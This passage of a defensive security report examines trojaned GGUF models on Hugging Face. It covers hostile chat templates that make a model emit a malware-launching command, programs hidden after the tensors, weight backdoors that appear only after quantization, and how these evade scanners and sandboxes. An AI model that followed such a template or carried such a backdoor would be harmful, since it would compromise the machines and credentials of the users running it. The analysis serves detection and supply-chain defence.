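Before 26 November, the length comparison was the only check on this list that could reliably have revealed the problem. It detects surplus data but doesn't identify it. A search for known malware might have recognised the program in one file, but the attacker had compressed the copy in the other. ThreatRoundup relays Düzgün's finding that antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's antivirus scan examines only files under 2 GB, so it may not have covered the larger model. A model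 with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB at four bits per weight.

Comparing the weights with the original developer's could even have misled a reviewer. Mir2k advertised both models as uncensored, meaning that somebody had altered them to refuse fewer requests, so the comparison would probably have found differences unrelated to the trojan.

The sandbox test could also have missed the trojan. The model only wrote the command, so the host would have shown nothing unusual unless the tester ran it. Even then, a Linux sandbox could not have run a Windows trojan, and Faisal notes that the trojan checked for virtual machines and analysis tools before continuing.

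For the timdedid models, the most useful test would have been a functional trap with a dummy command line. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" contains the trigger, and answering it doesn't require a command. A tester who gave the model no tools might have seen nothing wrong.

Suppose an organisation had approved a Mir2k model on 25 November after reading its template, running it in a sandbox and trying 1,000 prompts. All three results would have been correct for that file. The next day the repository had the same name but a different file, so a server that fetched the model by name would have received the new file under the old approval. The new template changed the file's hash, so a server that accepted only the approved hash would have refused the new version until somebody scanned it. The approved file would still have contained the trojan, but not the template that led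 users to start it.

### Harms and layers

The next table extends the comparison to other harms.

| Harm | Format | Static | Sandbox | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle code that runs during loading | Only identifies the format | Yes, with false alarms | Yes, if the code acts | No |
| Custom Python linked from the configuration | No | Yes | Yes, if the loader runs it | No |
| A script that the user must start | No | Yes, if the scanner reads scripts | Only if the tester starts it | No |
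| A program after the last GGUF tensor | Yes, by comparing lengths | Sometimes | Only if something starts it | No |
| A template that misleads the model | No | Yes, best with the original template | Rarely | Yes, if a prompt meets the condition |
| An altered tokenizer | No | Yes, with the original tokenizer | No | Sometimes |
| A backdoor in the weights | No | Uncertain, even if the scanner checks weight statistics | No | Sometimes |

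A "yes" means the layer can detect the harm but may miss it. The layers complement one another well for detecting malicious code, because static analysis and a sandbox run can reveal different evidence of the same attack. They offer much less protection against a backdoor in the weights.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a supplier reports that its format check misses 20% of malicious models, its code scan 10% and its probe 40%. Multiplying these gives

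0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.008,

which suggests that only 0.8% of malicious models would get through. For a backdoor held only in the weights, this is wrong. The file is well formed and contains no hostile code, so the format check and the code scan pass it every time. The correct calculation is

1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.40.

The probe misses 40% of these backdoors and the other layers catch none of them, so the layers together still miss 40%, fifty times the rate implied by the supplier's figures.

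Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the rates all refer to the same kind of attack and the layers miss attacks independently. The second condition often fails too. Two probes that each miss 40% of attacks would together miss 16% if their failures were independent. But if both rely on text the model has memorised, they are likely to fail on the same models and could together miss the full 40%. In general, two layers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ together miss at least *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two rates. In eBay's benchmark, adding two scanners to ModelAudit caught no more malicious files, but ModelAudit had already flagged them all.

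The overall rate also depends on which attacks people attempt. Imagine that 90% of attacks use code that runs during loading and 10% use backdoors in the weights. Static analysis misses 10% of the code attacks, a sandbox run misses 20%, and their failures are independent, so together they miss 2%. The probe misses 40% of the weight backdoors. The total is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.058.

About 5.8% of attacks get through, and more than two-thirds of those are weight backdoors. If the supplier cut the miss rate of static analysis to 1%, the total would fall only to 4.2%. If every attacker switched to weight backdoors, the total would rise to 40% without any change in the scanner. An organisation should therefore ask for a separate miss rate for each kind of harm.

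### How false alarms add up

Each extra layer can also flag harmless models. Suppose three layers have false positive rates of 2%, 5% and 3%, their errors are independent, and any alarm blocks the model. A harmless model gets through only if all three layers pass it:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 0.097.

The scanner would block about 9.7% of harmless models, nearly twice the false-alarm rate of its noisiest layer. The figure would fall to 5% if the other two layers raised false alarms only on models the noisiest layer had already flagged, and rise to 10% if no harmless model set off more than one layer.

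It is better to hold a model after a single alarm, and have a person or a more specific test examine that alarm, than to block a model only when at least two layers raise one. With the same independent rates, requiring two alarms would reduce false alarms to about 0.3%. But it would also admit almost every weight backdoor, because usually only the probe can detect one, and a second alarm would come only by accident. A Mir2k file from 24 November would probably have passed too, since only the length comparison was likely to flag it.

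### Five malicious models among 226,310

False alarms become more troublesome when attacks are rare. According to Faisal, the hub held 226,310 GGUF repositories on the day of Düzgün's scan. A scanner with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 2,263 of them by mistake. If it also caught all five malicious models, the share of its alarms that were correct would be

5 / (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.22%,

or about one in 454. To raise no more false alarms than correct ones, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.002%.

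Few tests are large enough to demonstrate such a rate. Digregorio and colleagues came close with RE-MOAT, which raised no false alarms on nearly 78,000 PyTorch and Keras files. By the formula for clean probes, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.0038%, or about nine false alarms among 226,310 files. RE-MOAT would also probably have missed the Mir2k models, because it is a sandbox tool.

The count of five comes from one scan, and the true number could be higher. Düzgün looked for hostile templates and hidden data, so the count can't include a backdoor stored only in the weights. It also covers only a single day. Five of the six repositories that HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter in May had GGUF in their names, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Their malware came through a Python script, so a scanner that examined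 only the GGUF format could have missed them.

The scanner is still useful even though only a small share of its alarms are correct. A randomly chosen GGUF repository had about a 1 in 45,000 chance of being one of the five before the scan. After an alarm, the chance is 1 in 454, about a hundred times higher. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look, but not an accusation against the publisher.

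The workload is also much smaller for a single organisation than for the hub. An organisation that downloads 200 models a year would get about two false alarms from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 19 from the three layers with a combined rate of 9.7%. A security team could review either number by hand.

### The gap between checking and loading

If software fetches a model again after the scan, it may load different bytes. In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) disclosed three flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library that show several ways in which separating the scan from the load can fail.

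Diffusers fetched a model in two requests and applied the `trust_remote_code` check only to the first, as The Hacker News explains. If someone changed the repository between the requests, the library could run unchecked code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests and occurred only on a first download. A popular repository has so many downloads that some could still fall within that gap. As of 27 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, showed no evidence that anyone had used this flaw in an attack.

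The other two flaws did not depend on timing. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the developers had put the check in the function that downloads a model, not at the point where the library loads custom code. Any route that skipped the download function also skipped the check, including one that loaded a model already on the user's disk. In the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader identified custom code differently, so the loader could run a file the check had missed.

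Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all three by moving the check to the loading step. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers also found a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

An organisation can close the timing gap itself by keeping one fixed copy:

1. Choose an exact version of the repository and download all its files once, to storage that the organisation controls.
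2. Record a hash of every file.
3. Scan those files.
4. Check the hashes again, then load the same files with downloads switched off.

The scan has to use the downloaded files because the hub's web page may not match them. Pillar Security (2025) reported that an attacker could make the page display a clean template while the file contained a malicious one. When Pillar informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, both left it to users to vet models.

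A fixed copy would not have protected against the two flaws that did not depend on timing, since the copy could already have contained the hostile code. For those, the organisation needed the updated library or a static scan that listed every Python file. The Diffusers maintainers recommended looking for unexpected Python files as a temporary measure.

Probing a model only at full precision is also not enough if it will later be quantized to a smaller GGUF file, because quantization changes almost every stored weight. *Mind the Gap* shows that a model can be built to look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized. In one scenario, the rate of insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points after quantization.

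### Reject, quarantine or admit

The results of the layers have to lead to a decision. Palisade leaves this to a policy engine, but somebody still has to write the policy. The following rule fits the evidence:

| Result | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden program, a hostile instruction, confirmed hostile code or a hash that doesn't match | Reject | No legitimate use needs it, or the file is not the one the publisher released |
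| Custom code, an unexplained template change or unusual answers | Quarantine | Honest developers also produce these, so a person has to judge |
| A crash, a timeout, an unsupported format or a file only partly read | Quarantine | The scan has not reached a judgment |
| All relevant checks completed, with no unexplained findings | Admit with limited permissions | Some harms can pass every layer |

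An organisation that rejects an artifact should reject all of it. The gguf-radar tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged, which is useful for recovering a model that came from a trusted source. A cleaned copy of a model such as Mir2k's would still contain weights from someone who had tried to infect its users, so the organisation would do better to get the model from its original developer.

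A check that doesn't finish should be run again with more time, more memory or another tool. If no tool can finish, the model should stay in quarantine. Attackers can benefit from a policy that treats errors as passes. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report on malicious models found on the hub, describes defective files that security software could not analyse correctly but that still worked on the target computer.

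Limiting a model's permissions reduces the damage from anything the scans miss. A model that summarises documents needs no command line, no stored passwords and probably no internet access. If it must call tools, a person can approve any call that runs a program or sends data out. The timdedid attack depended on an agent that could run commands, so it would have failed without that permission, even if every scan had missed it.

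Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, gives a way to match controls to permissions. An organisation scores an artifact's authority, *A*, from 0 to 3 according to what it can affect. A sandboxed demonstration scores 1, and a model that needs custom code in a production system scores 3. It then scores, also from 0 to 3, how firmly it has identified the artifact (*I*), how well it controls the route by which the artifact arrives (*P*) and how quickly it can withdraw it (*R*). Direct admission is defensible only if

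min(*I*, *P*, *R*) ≥ *A*.

A Mir2k model that a developer fetches by name straight from the hub would score 1 for identity, because the file behind the name can change, and 0 for the route. By this rule, the developer should not run the model, even in a test. Fixing the exact version would raise the identity score to 2, and fetching the model from the organisation's own store would raise the route score to 2. An identity score of 3 also requires support such as a signature or a trusted publisher.

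Brandes's model is one researcher's proposal, without measurements of how well it prevents attacks. It also leaves the AI model's behaviour to separate checks, so an organisation could score 3 for every control and still admit a backdoored AI model. It works best alongside the scans, to decide how much authority an AI model with clean results should receive.

A decision also has to expire. The organisation should rescan after a major update to the scanner's rules and after any change to a file, including the template, configuration or tokenizer. If the software that loads the model is updated, or the model is given a new permission such as access to e-mail, it may not be necessary to repeat every scan, but somebody should check whether the earlier approval covered the change.

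If a later report shows that a model is malicious, the organisation also needs to find every copy of it. Hugging Face's action against the five repositories did not remove the files from users' computers or Ollama. KIberblick advises searching servers, caches and internal model stores by hash, since someone may have renamed the files. It also advises against deleting a copy before deciding whether it is needed as evidence.

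### How strict should the rule be?

One argument for leniency is that strict scanners block a lot of harmless material. New architectures often need custom code, so banning it can keep a research team from using the models it most wants to study. Strict rules can also weaken security if staff grow used to false alarms and approve everything, or download models on personal machines.

The argument for strict checks is that admitting one malicious model can do far more harm than many unnecessary reviews. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run files from the fake Privacy Filter to treat the whole computer as compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Users had to isolate and wipe the machine, then replace every password, access key and session stored on it. A company might also have to report the breach under data protection law.

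A simple calculation shows when a review is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged model is malicious, *L* the loss from admitting it and *B* the cost of holding and reviewing a harmless one. If the review would catch the attack, holding the model makes sense when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs €400 and a successful attack costs €500,000. A review then pays for itself when *p* is above about 0.08%. For the hub's GGUF models, an alarm from the scanner with a 1% false positive rate gives *p* = 0.22%, so a review is worthwhile even though more than 99% of such alarms are false. The three noisy layers have a combined false positive rate of 9.7%, which lowers *p* to about 0.02%, and a review then costs more than it saves.

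The answer also depends on the source of the model. If malicious models were ten times as common among new and unknown accounts, *p* after an alarm from the noisy layers would be about 0.23% for those accounts, enough to justify the review. Mir2k was such an account. ThreatRoundup reports that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release. A single strictness setting for all models would ignore their source.

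Strict rules are also less of a burden when there is a good substitute. An organisation that refuses a stranger's GGUF file can often use the developer's official version, or convert the original weights itself and scan the result. If it refuses a pickle file, it can use the safetensors version when the repository offers one. The decision is harder when a model needs custom code and has no substitute, because the organisation then has to weigh the effort of reading the code against the value of the model.
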